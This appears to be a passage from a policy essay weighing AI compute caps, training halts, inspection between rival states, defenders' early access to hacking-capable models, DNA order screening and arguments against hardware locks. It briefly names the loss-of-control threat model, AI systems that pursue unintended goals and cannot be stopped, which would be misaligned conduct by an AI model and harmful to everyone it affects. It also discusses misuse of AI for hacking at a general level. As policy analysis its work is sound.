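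The argument is more convincing for a register of large data centres than for a ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP. A register costs little and has other uses, so it may be worth having even if the danger is decades away. A ban is expensive from the first day. Scher and colleagues defend an early ban by arguing that stopping after a dangerous model exists would mean controlling its use everywhere. That is a good reason to stop before such a model exists, but it does not show that a ban is needed now.

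### Whether rivals could check one another

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Each government would therefore want proof that the other had stopped.

The usual precedent is START, the series of treaties on long-range nuclear weapons under which Washington and Moscow inspected each other's sites despite deep mistrust. AI would be harder to inspect in one respect, because inspectors can count missiles but cannot tell by looking at a chip whether it is training a model or answering a customer's question. Until chips can report this reliably, the draft relies on people and cameras inside the buildings. Military data centres are a particular problem because they hold the most secrets and rivals have the most reason to inspect them.

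Small sites may also be hard to find. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies can easily find data centres with 100,000 chips and can probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect serious difficulty below 100. At the speed and use assumed above, 1,000 hidden chips would reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, but that limit is below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous. The same site would need about eight years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. The 33,000 or so chips that a billion dollars buys would need three months, so the smuggling cases are relevant here too.

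Hidden research would be harder still to find, because a small team working on algorithms leaves few outward signs. Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, considers this one of the biggest uncertainties. He cites the Soviet Union, which ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after joining the treaty that banned such weapons. He also finds the surveillance needed to rule out secret research frightening. He expects a large coalition could use controls on computing to hold back the most dangerous systems for a few years, but doubts it could do so for decades.

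Carlsmith is more hopeful that rivals would want to comply. He thinks the AI race may be closer to a stag hunt, a game in which each player prefers to cooperate as long as the other does, than to a prisoner's dilemma. People often compare the race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by breaking an agreement whatever the other does.

In his example, the risk of human extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both hold back. Suppose a government values extinction at 0, a world it leads at 100, and a world its rival leads at 40. If both hold back, it expects a world halfway between those two, worth 70. If both rush, each is equally likely to be first.

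| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Government holds back** | 63 | 16 |
| **Government rushes** | 50 | 33 |

The government does best by copying its rival, so inspections that show the rival holding back give it a reason to do the same. But if it valued a rival-led world at less than about 11, it would gain by rushing even if the rival had stopped. Carlsmith acknowledges that a government that does not believe in the risk of extinction would see no reason to hold back at all.

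### What happens when the halt ends

A halt might also make later progress more sudden. Suppose that chip factories keep working during a two-year halt and the world's AI computing power doubles each year. Algorithms also keep improving at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, so each year a given ability needs a third as much computation as the year before. When the halt ends, developers have four times the computing power and methods nine times as efficient, so they can train with the equivalent of 36 times as much computing power as before, all at once.

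Carlsmith mentions such an "overhang" as one way restraint could do harm, because society would have had no chance to adapt to the intermediate steps. The risk seems greatest for a plan like Buterin's if it only reduced computing power while factories and researchers continued their work. Scher and colleagues would reduce the risk by restricting research and perhaps chip production, but this would require a far more intrusive agreement.

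Developers need not resume at full speed. Carlsmith prefers a series of checks to a single pause, with each new level of AI needing approval before anyone builds it. A government could likewise raise a cap in steps, perhaps by a factor of three each time. This works only while the agreement holds, because if it collapses in a dispute, nobody will manage the release of the idle hardware and both sides will have new reasons to hurry.

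### A plan designed for loss of control

Like Carlsmith, Scher and colleagues worry mainly about losing control of AI, meaning that systems pursue goals nobody intended and people cannot stop them. Both also expect restraint to help against misuse, but the limits are less suited to that purpose.

The criminal gang with thirteen chips would have 1,040 gigabytes of memory and less computing power than sixteen H100s. Its cluster would fall below both limits, so nobody would inspect it. Fraud and faked images made on home computers would continue unchanged.

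Aguirre's limit on running speed would not stop a hacking agent either. A model with a trillion parameters could produce about 50 million tokens a second before reaching the limit. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run through AISI's hardest simulated network used about 1,300 tokens a second.

A halt on training could still help by keeping better models from the gang. The NCSC's Peter Haigh expects an open-weight model of similar hacking skill during 2027. If training it takes more than 10²⁴ FLOP, an earlier ban could prevent its release. A ban that began after the release would leave the file in circulation and could only limit further training. The deadline for preventing this kind of misuse is therefore the release of one capable open model, which may come long before superintelligence.

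Caps have an advantage over export controls when a large company or a powerful state might misuse AI, because a cap applies to the largest owners first. But whoever enforces the cap gains power. Carlsmith's greatest worry about restraint is that it could concentrate control over AI in one project or one dominant country. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement they propose creates some openings for authoritarian abuse, but argue that superintelligence in the hands of a few people would create more.

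### Building the brakes without using them

Carlsmith separates the decision to build "the brakes" from the decision to apply them. He thinks the case for building them is strong, because some dangers may become clear only when little time remains, while inspection systems and trust between governments take years to develop. Collingridge recommended keeping options open for much the same reason.

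As a rough example, if there is a one in twenty chance that governments will need a halt, and a one in five chance that preparing now would turn a failed halt into a successful one, the preparations are worth up to 1% of the loss that the halt would prevent. If that loss is a catastrophe that kills hundreds of millions of people, the benefit easily exceeds the cost of even a large chip-tracking programme. Someone who thinks the chance of needing a halt is one in a million will reach a different answer. Whatever the estimate, the risk of abuse should also be weighed against the benefit.

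Starting a halt needs a separate justification, because delay also does harm. About 0.75% of the world's people die each year, and Carlsmith assumes a 0.1% annual risk of a catastrophe from causes other than AI that would end humanity or ruin its future. Safe superintelligence might greatly reduce both. He calculates that even if it eliminated them, another year's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks the first few years of a halt could easily achieve that, since researchers would solve the easier safety problems first, but that each further year would help less.

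He therefore rejects the demand, which he attributes to some supporters of a halt, that development should wait for something like proof of safety. He also wants those supporters to stay open to the possibility that a halt will do more harm than good, even while AI still poses a serious risk. To limit abuse of caps and halts, he suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, publishing what they do, and giving their powers an expiry date.

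## The case for preparing society instead

Governments use export controls and caps on training to try to keep dangerous models away from people who would misuse them. Supporters of resilience expect such people to get the models eventually, and want governments to use the time until then to make attacks harder to carry out and easier to survive.

### Toner's adaptation buffer

Toner accepts most of the case for nonproliferation, but not its conclusion that governments must indefinitely deny access to AI models that are good at programming and science. She agrees that these models could make it much easier to attack a power grid or release a new pathogen, that some people would try, that society cannot yet reliably stop them, and that a single success could kill thousands or millions.

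Toner's reason is that a fixed capability keeps getting cheaper, so trying to deny access to it permanently becomes more intrusive and less effective every year. Some supporters of open-weight models conclude only that governments should not try to deny access. Toner thinks this leaves the original problem unsolved, because if the capability is going to spread, somebody has to prepare for it.

Capabilities appear in the best private models before they become widely available. Toner calls this interval an "adaptation buffer". Defenders can use it to prepare, because they already know what attackers will soon be able to do. If a leading model can break into a simulated power company, the owners of real power companies can use that model to look for their own weak points before criminals have one like it.

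Toner would lengthen the buffer by having open models arrive later and defenders start earlier. AI companies already tend to keep their best models private, and open models of similar skill follow months or years later. She values that delay and would accept limited efforts to extend it. Better forecasts would give defenders an earlier start, which is one reason she welcomes trials that measure how much AI models help beginners in biology. She also sees a place for chip export controls aimed at frontier AI.

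The two sides disagree less than the debate suggests. Toner says that when she presses people who call for nonproliferation, many turn out to want a delay of a year or two so that defenders can prepare. Hendrycks and colleagues do seem to want lasting denial, so her objection applies to them.

She accepts that the buffer may be too short. A new technique could suddenly make models people already have much better at hacking, or the owners of critical infrastructure may be unable to change their practices in time. She is pessimistic about society's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years. She limits her argument to misuse, and is less hopeful that people could adapt to AI systems that escape human control.

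### One chokepoint or many defences

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. If hospitals were safe only because attackers could not afford to train a good enough model, one discovery that made training much cheaper would remove all their protection at once. The damage would be worse if nobody had improved the hospitals' own defences in the meantime.

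Kapoor and Narayanan also worry about what governments would do to keep such a chokepoint closed. They describe three marks of an "extraordinary" intervention. It restricts people because of harms that have not yet happened. It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as the makers of a tool that others misuse. And it bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration. A measure with more of these marks needs a stronger justification.

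They regard chip export controls as fairly modest, but they expect that a government determined to stop capabilities from spreading would also have to license models and restrict open-weight releases. They ask supporters of such measures to say how far they would go.

Kapoor and Narayanan say governments have neglected resilience because it requires many institutions to act. A president can give orders to a few AI companies, but better defences require legislators to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals, schools and utilities to change how they work. The US government is not very good at this. Kapoor and Narayanan see that as a reason to improve ordinary policymaking, but it is also a reason to doubt that the defences will be ready in time.

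### Three places to interrupt an attack

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path from an AI capability to the damage it causes into five steps: somebody develops the capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, this causes an initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Limits on chips or training act on the first two steps, while adaptation acts on the other three through avoidance, defence and remedy.

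The table shows the last three steps for the criminal gang with thirteen chips. Most of the measures come from Bernardi and colleagues' example of an attack on infrastructure.

| Step | What happens | Type of measure | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | The gang sends AI agents against hospital networks | Avoidance: make the attempt harder or more costly | Agreements to prosecute hackers across borders; early detection of intruders |
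| Initial harm | The agents get in and lock the patient records | Defence: make the attempt fail | Faster repair of flaws; sharing warnings between hospitals |
| Wider effects | Doctors cannot see test results, and ambulances go elsewhere | Remedy: limit the damage | Spare systems; rehearsed plans for restoring service; compensation |

None of these measures has to work perfectly. Suppose that avoidance prevents 30% of attempts, defence stops half of the rest, and remedy halves the damage from those that succeed. The expected damage is then 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 17.5% of what it would have been.

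Cheaper hardware can undo this gain. If it lets the gang attack ten times as many hospitals, total damage rises to 1.75 times the original level, even though every measure works as well as before. Fixing a flaw in software that all the hospitals use does not lose its effect when attacks increase.

Bernardi and colleagues want society to repeatedly identify risks, choose responses, and carry them out while measuring whether they work. AI Resilience's *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* offers road safety as a precedent. Road deaths began to fall around 1970, even as the number of vehicles kept growing, thanks to seat belts, airbags, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving. The precedent is encouraging about what adaptation can achieve, but progress was slow, as cars had been killing people for more than half a century by then.

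### How long the buffer lasts

In 2025, Toner estimated the gap at a couple of years, while Kapoor and Narayanan say it is "at most a few months". The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Kapoor and Narayanan's gap ends when the public can use a similar model, even if it runs in a company's data centre. Toner's ends only when the model can run on a gaming computer at home. If both estimates are right, the buffer closes first for a gang that can rent thirteen chips and later for someone with a gaming computer.

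Better hardware mostly shortens the second stage. The gang's terabyte-sized model would have to shrink roughly 31-fold to fit into a home computer's 32 gigabytes of memory. If models of equal skill shrink threefold each year, this takes a little over three years. If home computers' memory also doubles every two years, it takes less than two and a half years. If models shrink tenfold a year, as in Puri's leaderboard data, it takes about eighteen months, and the extra memory saves only ten weeks. Better hardware therefore shortens the buffer most when software is improving slowly.

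A few months may be enough to fix flaws in software that has paid staff, require a second proof of identity at login, or check that backups work. Replacing equipment takes much longer. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) mentions connected devices that stay in service for 20 years, and few hospitals could replace every scanner and pump that runs old software.

Most of the biological defences that Toner suggests are also slow. They include drugs and vaccines that work against many viruses, factories that can quickly scale up production, and better outbreak detection. Of her suggestions, only stockpiling protective equipment seems feasible within months. If the buffer is that short, governments have to start on the others before the dangerous capability appears, and they may misjudge it. Misjudging it is less of a problem here than with a cap on computing power, because a universal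 flu vaccine would be valuable even if no terrorist ever used AI.

### What defenders did with early access in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic deliberately created a buffer by giving about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview so they could repair important software, while withholding the model from the public because it did not consider anyone's safeguards strong enough. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, about 150 more organisations joined later.

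Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions before with an earlier model.

Open-source software, which has public code and is often maintained by volunteers, was slower to benefit. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had repaired 75 of them. Each repair took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic said that most of its reports were recent and that it expected many more repairs soon.

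VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger in November, of which only 217 were marked as fixed. In the previous two months, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes.

The resulting repair rate of 0.6% makes the programme look worse than it was. More than four-fifths of the findings were not yet listed individually in the ledger, because people have to check them first. Many maintainers had therefore probably never heard of them. The ledger is also incomplete. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave 421 repairs on its dashboard in September but 202 in its ledger. The ledger also omits flaws that partners fixed in their own products. Mozilla alone fixed 271, more than the ledger's total.

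Some of the findings were also less serious than they looked. Among flaws rated by both Anthropic's model and the software's maintainers, the model called 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers called only 51.3% that serious. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, reports that attackers have used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic. The flaws may have been of little use to attackers, or defenders may have repaired them in time. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier complains that Anthropic releases too little detail for outsiders to judge.

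In October Anthropic began offering maintainers a scanning service that leaves them more of the checking. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had received 34 reports that VulnCheck could see. They rejected 19 as not security flaws and confirmed six, all of low severity.

Code owners fix flaws faster when they have staff to do it. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) states that users of its scanning tool had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, and that software had automatically classed another 500,000 as fixed. These are the company's own figures and do not show how many of the flaws were dangerous. OpenAI also paid security researchers to check reports and prepare repairs alongside open-source maintainers, who accepted dozens of repairs in the first five days. That seems more useful than sending the maintainers more reports. OpenAI cites research finding that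 in 94% of the widely used projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90% of the code added in a year.

OpenAI's Daybreak programme offers cyber defenders models that refuse fewer requests. In a company test described in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of requests for advanced security work, compared with 1.5% for the standard GPT-5.6 Sol. Defenders therefore gain a good deal from access that the public does not have, but a criminal who passed the vetting would gain just as much. Anthropic has reduced that risk for a newer model, Mythos 5, by giving customers the results of the model's scans but no direct access to it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026).

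### When the same chips help both sides

Kapoor and Narayanan are fairly optimistic about the balance between attack and defence in computer security. Fuzzers, programs that feed other software huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks, have long found flaws faster than people can. Anyone can download them, yet they became mainly a tool for defenders, who know their own systems better and can test them more thoroughly. The comparison with AI is only partly reassuring, because a person still has to work out how to exploit the flaws a fuzzer finds, while AI agents can now do that too and then carry out the break-in.

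Some people argue that defenders with next year's model can always hold off attackers with this year's. Toner thinks this works to some extent in some cases. It works best when the defence is mostly computation, such as searching code for flaws, and less well when people then have to test a fix, schedule downtime and install the update on hundreds of machines.

An update also shows attackers where the flaw was. According to Help Net Security, Google has found at least one group whose AI agent turns a new update into a working attack with no human help. Faster hardware does the most harm to organisations that were only just installing updates in time. Suppose that attackers take five days to build an attack and a hospital takes 30 days to install the update, so it is exposed for 25 days. If faster chips and better models cut the attackers' time to half a day, the hospital's exposure rises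 only to 29.5 days. A hospital that installs updates in three days was safe before, but is now exposed for two and a half days.

The number of updates is also growing. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that Microsoft had issued more than 5,100 security fixes in 2026 by November, compared with around 100 a month the year before. Of about 95,000 flaws catalogued worldwide during the year, around 200 were on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. A small hospital could reasonably start with those, which come to four or five a week. But a flaw is listed only after attackers have used it, so this approach becomes riskier as attackers get faster.

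OpenAI has promised $1 billion to help defenders with small budgets. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) describes the money as credit for OpenAI's products, which the company wants recipients to use within six months. The priorities are water systems, the electric grid, state and local government, smaller banks, non-profits and open-source projects. Hospitals are not on that list, though public hospitals belong to an information-sharing group that is helping OpenAI run a pilot.

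These organisations probably lack skilled staff more than computing power. The United States has roughly 50,000 community water systems. If OpenAI divided the whole $1 billion in credit equally among them, each would get $20,000, enough for about 120 runs at the price of GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack on AISI's hardest network. But a small town also needs someone who can understand the results, change the settings of an old pump controller without interrupting the water supply, and do it again next month. OpenAI is also offering training and technical support, which may be worth more to such a town than the credit.

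More than 100 technology and security companies warned in August of a "narrowing window" before AI-enabled attacks put public services at severe risk, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools to Essential Services* (2026). Many of these companies sell the defences they recommend, but the Glasswing figures support their point that finding flaws is not enough.

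### Screening DNA orders

Defenders gain less from computing power in biology, where trials and manufacturing limit how fast they can work, but one biological defence needs very little of it. Someone with an excellent AI model and many chips still has to obtain physical DNA. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is. In Bernardi and colleagues' terms, this screening is a form of avoidance.

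Many large suppliers of synthetic DNA already screen orders voluntarily. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that on 5 November 2026 the US government issued a policy requiring federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers that screen both customers and orders. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, so the last parts will apply from October 2027.

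In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that can help novices make known pathogens. She may have been early, since novices in that year's laboratory trial gained little from language models. Even so, a fairly simple defence will have taken about two years to become compulsory for some American laboratories.

The U.S. DNA screening policy does not cover privately funded researchers or machines that laboratories already own. It also exempts sequences shorter than 50 base pairs, which worries the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that the agency carrying it out will have enough money. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* urges Congress to extend screening to everyone. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* described a House bill and a Senate bill on the subject that were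 still pending in September.

This screening policy is somewhat extraordinary by Kapoor and Narayanan's own three criteria. It burdens suppliers and honest researchers before anyone has carried out such an attack, and the executive branch adopted it without waiting for Congress. Yet they recommend better screening. The burden is small and does not have to grow each time chips get cheaper. That is probably a better reason to prefer screening to chip controls than the three criteria provide.

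Other countries matter too, because a customer could order from abroad. China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers, by ChinaTalk's count. Britain has only issued guidance, though The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* reports that ministers are considering a law. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening anyway to keep American customers.

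AI could also make screening harder, because a model might design a dangerous sequence that does not resemble any known pathogen. From 13 October 2026, an American standard was due to require suppliers to recognise sequences by what they do. Eleven days before that date, the government had still not published its promised guidance on how to do this, according to *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026).

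*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets 2030 targets for more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers, and for 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% screen and nine in ten of those catch a dangerous order, an attacker who picks a supplier at random has a 72% chance of failing. An attacker who knows which suppliers do not screen can order from one of them, so Monrad and colleagues also want to keep that information hard to find.

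Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University calls screening necessary but only one of many tools, since people can alter DNA without ordering it. She would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in any pandemic, natural or deliberate.

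## The case against restricting hardware

A fourth group opposes limits on general-purpose chips, even if such limits could gain time. Its members would rather punish people who use computers to do harm, and they object most strongly to limits built into the hardware.

The novelist and digital-rights campaigner Cory Doctorow (2011) gave a well-known version of this view in *The Coming War on General Computation*, which compares computers to wheels. Bank robbers use wheels to get away, but nobody knows how to make a wheel that works for everyone except bank robbers, and no sensible legislator would ask for one. Legislators can ban hands-free phones in cars because a car without one is still a car. Doctorow thinks they mistakenly see programs as features they can remove from a computer in the same way. A computer is closer to a wheel, because the same circuits run every program.

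### A machine that refuses its owner

Doctorow argues that a legislator who asks for a computer that runs every program except one will get an ordinary computer with an extra program that monitors the owner and sometimes blocks their commands. On his website, Pluralistic, he distinguishes this from a machine that is unable to do the forbidden thing. Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to stay below an American performance limit so that Nvidia could sell it in China, is an example of such a machine. Doctorow's argument therefore applies to locks and remote switches, but not to slower chips or export licences.

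Doctorow (2012), in *The Coming Civil War over General Purpose Computing*, explains why building computers to refuse certain programs weakens security. Owners would remove the program that enforces the refusal if they could, so its designers have to hide it and prevent anyone from stopping it. An intruder who takes control of the hidden program can then act without the owner noticing. Sony sold six million music CDs that secretly installed a program to prevent copying and made the computer conceal it. Within weeks, other people were using the same trick to hide malicious software. Hidden controls also make surveillance easy. A school district near Philadelphia gave its pupils laptops with concealed software and used it to photograph them thousands of times, at home and at school.

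Doctorow adds that a government that relies on a lock will be tempted to outlaw explanations of how the lock works. Researchers could then get into trouble for warning people that it lets strangers watch them through their own cameras.

Nvidia made a similar case in August 2025 in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, pointing out that its processors are in MRI scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars as well as data centres. If the same remote switch controlled all of them, one stolen key could disable them all. A switch could also do harm by malfunctioning. If a million chips had to renew a licence every month and renewal worked 99.9% of the time, a thousand would stop working each month, some of them perhaps in hospitals.

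The company has a commercial interest in avoiding such rules, and its statement mainly concerns switches that someone could use without the owner's knowledge or consent. Infobae notes that the Chip Security Act would only let officials locate a chip, not turn it off. Security specialists cited in TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* think location checks need not weaken a chip or expose customers' data. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, argues that chips already transmit data about their temperature and power use, so a location check would add little. Nvidia now requires some foreign customers to use software that reports location.

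Still, some legislators want restrictions built into chips. In 2025 Congressman Bill Foster told Reuters that he wanted rules to stop chips from starting up without a proper export licence. He plans to introduce a bill next year that would require each advanced processor to verify its licence.

Many computers contain a Trusted Platform Module, a small component that stores secret keys and can check which software is about to start. Doctorow welcomes such components when they provide what he calls "certainty", meaning that the owner decides whom to trust and the component accurately reports what it finds. He contrasts this with "lockdown", in which the manufacturer decides which software may run. By the same reasoning, an owner worried about theft might be glad of a location check, provided the owner can see what it sends and switch it off. A government trying to catch smugglers cannot let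 owners switch it off, because the smugglers would do so too.

Doctorow also makes a partial concession for aircraft and nuclear reactors. Inspectors already visit these without notice, so government control over their software might not spread to everyday life. A data centre with 100,000 AI chips has more in common with a reactor than with a laptop. Someone could therefore accept most of his argument and still support inspections of the largest data centres.

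### China's questions about the H20

Suspicion of a back door can hurt a chip's sales even if none exists. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible back doors in the H20. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and American experts' statements that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were already mature, but did not describe a particular flaw.

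Nvidia denied the accusation in the August statement, which Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* notes it published in English and Chinese. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports that Chinese authorities had by then sent notices discouraging companies from using the H20, especially for government work. The Chip Security Act gave Beijing grounds for distrust while it was still only a bill.

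It is harder to tell whether the distrust was sincere. When China blocked most imports of the more powerful H200 in January 2026, observers suggested that it might be protecting its own chipmakers or seeking an advantage in trade talks, according to BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026). Chinese companies had ordered about two million H200s for the year, worth more than $54 billion, so the distrust does not seem to have deterred them. In November, The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026) reported that Beijing was still slow to approve purchases.

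Governments often distrust foreign hardware even without any such law. The United States has for years accused Chinese companies such as Huawei and the drone maker DJI of selling insecure products. The H20 affair is fairly good evidence that tracking proposals can make a product harder to sell, but weak evidence that they caused most of Nvidia's difficulties in China.

### Who holds the keys

Even a perfectly secure lock on hardware would give power to whoever controls it. Doctorow imagined Iran's government allowing people to import only computers that it could use to spy on them undetected. If AI chips required a licence, a government could refuse one to a hostile newspaper or a university that had angered a minister. The possibility of refusal might be enough to silence critics, because people who depend on a licence are careful not to offend those who grant it.

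In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan expect such powers to grow, because other digital technologies with dangerous uses will follow AI and each may bring demands for similar controls. As an older example of how fear of a technology can enlarge the state, they cite terrorists' use of dynamite, which contributed to the growth of FBI surveillance.

Owning the hardware also gives power. A clinic that rents its chips, as Barnett would prefer, depends on a provider who can raise the price or close the account. In his 2012 lecture, summarized in *The Coming Century of War Against Your Computer* (Brand, 2012), Doctorow advises people to keep their own machines, with their own processors and storage, because owners have so much power over users. He also cites the first office spreadsheets, when employees brought personal computers to work against the wishes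 of their IT departments and did useful things with them that nobody at headquarters had planned.

Licences can favour large companies too. Suppose complying with a licensing system costs every company $200,000 a year. A company with 100,000 chips would pay $2 a chip, while a start-up with 13 would pay about $15,000 a chip, half the price of a $30,000 chip. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can’t Export-Control the Future* argues that debates about AI policy too often confuse national security with protecting established companies.

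The worry about concentrated power is a stronger argument against imposing locks and licences on small buyers than against capping the largest clusters. Such a cap would not restrict clinics or start-ups, and it would reduce the advantage that the richest buyers have in an unrestricted market.

### What limits cost lawful users

Doctorow expects limits on computers to burden honest users, as early copy protection did. To prevent copying, early software companies made customers look up answers in a bulky manual or plug a special device into the computer. These checks inconvenienced paying customers and kept their backup copies from working. People who copied the software illegally were unaffected, because an expert had removed the check before passing the software on.

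The trade in smuggled chips gives him some support. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes vendors at a market in Shenzhen openly selling restricted H100s, and cites a newspaper investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. A university that obeys the law may have to wait for a licence while a criminal gang buys thirteen chips from a smuggler. But the comparison with copied software goes too far, because one expert can unlock a program for millions of people at almost no cost, whereas a smuggler has to buy and move every chip, and charges for it.

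Some measures are much more likely to be worth their cost than others. Suppose that 100,000 organisations obtain small clusters each year and that ten of them are criminal gangs. An identity check that cost each organisation $500 would cost $50 million in total, or $10 million per gang if it stopped five of them. That may be less than the damage a gang can do to hospitals. A ban that cost each organisation $100,000 would cost $10 billion in total, or $1 billion per gang even if it stopped all ten.

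Export controls have already cost chipmakers billions. Thubron, in *Nvidia says no backdoors, kill switches, or spyware in its chips*, puts Nvidia's write-off at $4.5 billion after the American government stopped H20 sales in April 2025. Supporters would reply that the controls are meant to prevent sales to a rival. Critics fear that American companies will fall behind technically if they lose those customers. The International Center for Law & Economics would rather put safeguards where people use AI models, such as identity checks and monitoring by cloud companies. These would not help against someone who runs a model on a private computer.

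In that case, opponents of hardware limits would rely on laws against harmful conduct. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill that originally would have made it a crime to publish bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that became law covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. A similar law for AI would punish the gang and any knowing accomplices, but not the shop that sold the chips. It would be weak against a gang abroad and would do little to deter someone who plans a pandemic and does not expect to survive it.

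### How encryption escaped control

The closest historical precedent is encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s, governments dominated research on it, partly because a computer could cost millions of dollars. In 1977 three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described RSA, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. American officials could not keep the method secret, but for years most people could not afford a computer fast enough to make much use of it.

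By the early 1990s home computers were fast enough to run strong encryption. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program that soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years on suspicion of exporting a weapon without a licence, then dropped the case.

American export rules at the time generally limited mass-market software to 40-bit encryption keys, which allow about 1.1 trillion combinations. In January 1997, a graduate student at Berkeley found such a key in three and a half hours, using about 250 university computers. American companies therefore had to sell foreign customers encryption that a student could break, while those customers could get PGP, a stronger program, for free. In 2015, years after the limit had ended, researchers found that roughly a third of encrypted websites still accepted the old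 export setting, which attackers could force some browsers to use.

The American government also tried a built-in back door. Its Clipper Chip, introduced in 1993, would have encrypted telephone calls while officials kept a spare key. In 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed that users could keep the encryption and shut the government out, so the chip failed even as a means of surveillance. Few people bought it. Nvidia cites the chip as proof that back doors invite tampering by hostile outsiders, but the flaw that made it notorious was the one Blaze found, which let the chip's own users evade surveillance.

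Court rulings and executive branch decisions had removed most of the controls on encryption by 2000. Encryption now protects online banking, shopping and medical records. It has also helped criminals, including gangs that encrypt a hospital's files and demand money for the key. Few people would give up secure banking to prevent that, especially since the gangs could write their own encryption software.

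### A technology that favours attackers

One reply is that this history is accurate but the lesson drawn from it is wrong. The spread of encryption did mostly good because encryption mainly protects people. Each bit added to a key doubles the number of combinations an attacker has to try but adds almost no work for the user. If attackers' computers become a thousand times faster, ten more bits restore the old level of safety.

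If faster computers had instead made codes easier to break than to strengthen, more and more people could have emptied bank accounts and read state secrets as home computers improved. Governments would have had good reason to keep codebreaking methods from the public, and researchers who published them would now look reckless.

If AI favours attackers in this way, its spread would be a disaster, but it would be no easier to stop. Cheap computers and the internet would have spread codebreaking programs around the world just as they spread PGP. Because AI may favour attackers, a government cannot assume that things will turn out well once control fails, which makes any delay it can get more valuable.

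Several kinds of evidence would help show which case AI resembles. In simulated networks, attackers succeed less often when AI agents defend the machines. A more informative test would give both sides ten times as much computing power and see whether attackers succeed more or less often. Developers could also scan the same program with each new model. If they find fewer serious flaws each time, the supply of flaws is limited and defenders are using it up. If every new model finds hundreds more in code that older models already checked, attackers can expect to find more too.

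The open-weight hacking model that Haigh expects in 2027 would be a harsher test. Investigators could compare break-ins at organisations that install updates within days and at those that take a month. If break-ins rise only at the slower organisations, quick updating is a working defence, and the task is to get more organisations to do it. If they rise equally in both groups, AI looks more like codebreaking.

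Computer security may turn out as well as encryption did in the long run, but still go badly at first. Even Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that in the early years of the internet, teenagers could take leading shopping sites and search engines offline.

In biology, whether AI helps attackers more than defenders depends on how much it shortens the time to make a pathogen compared with the time to make and distribute a vaccine. If the first falls from years to weeks and the second only from a year to ten months, attackers gain. The balance may differ in other fields, but they all use the same chips. A government that restricted chips because of biology would also restrict them for people defending computer networks, so it would first need evidence that a lack of computing power holds biological attackers back. The 2025 trial with beginners suggests that this was not what held the beginners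 back.

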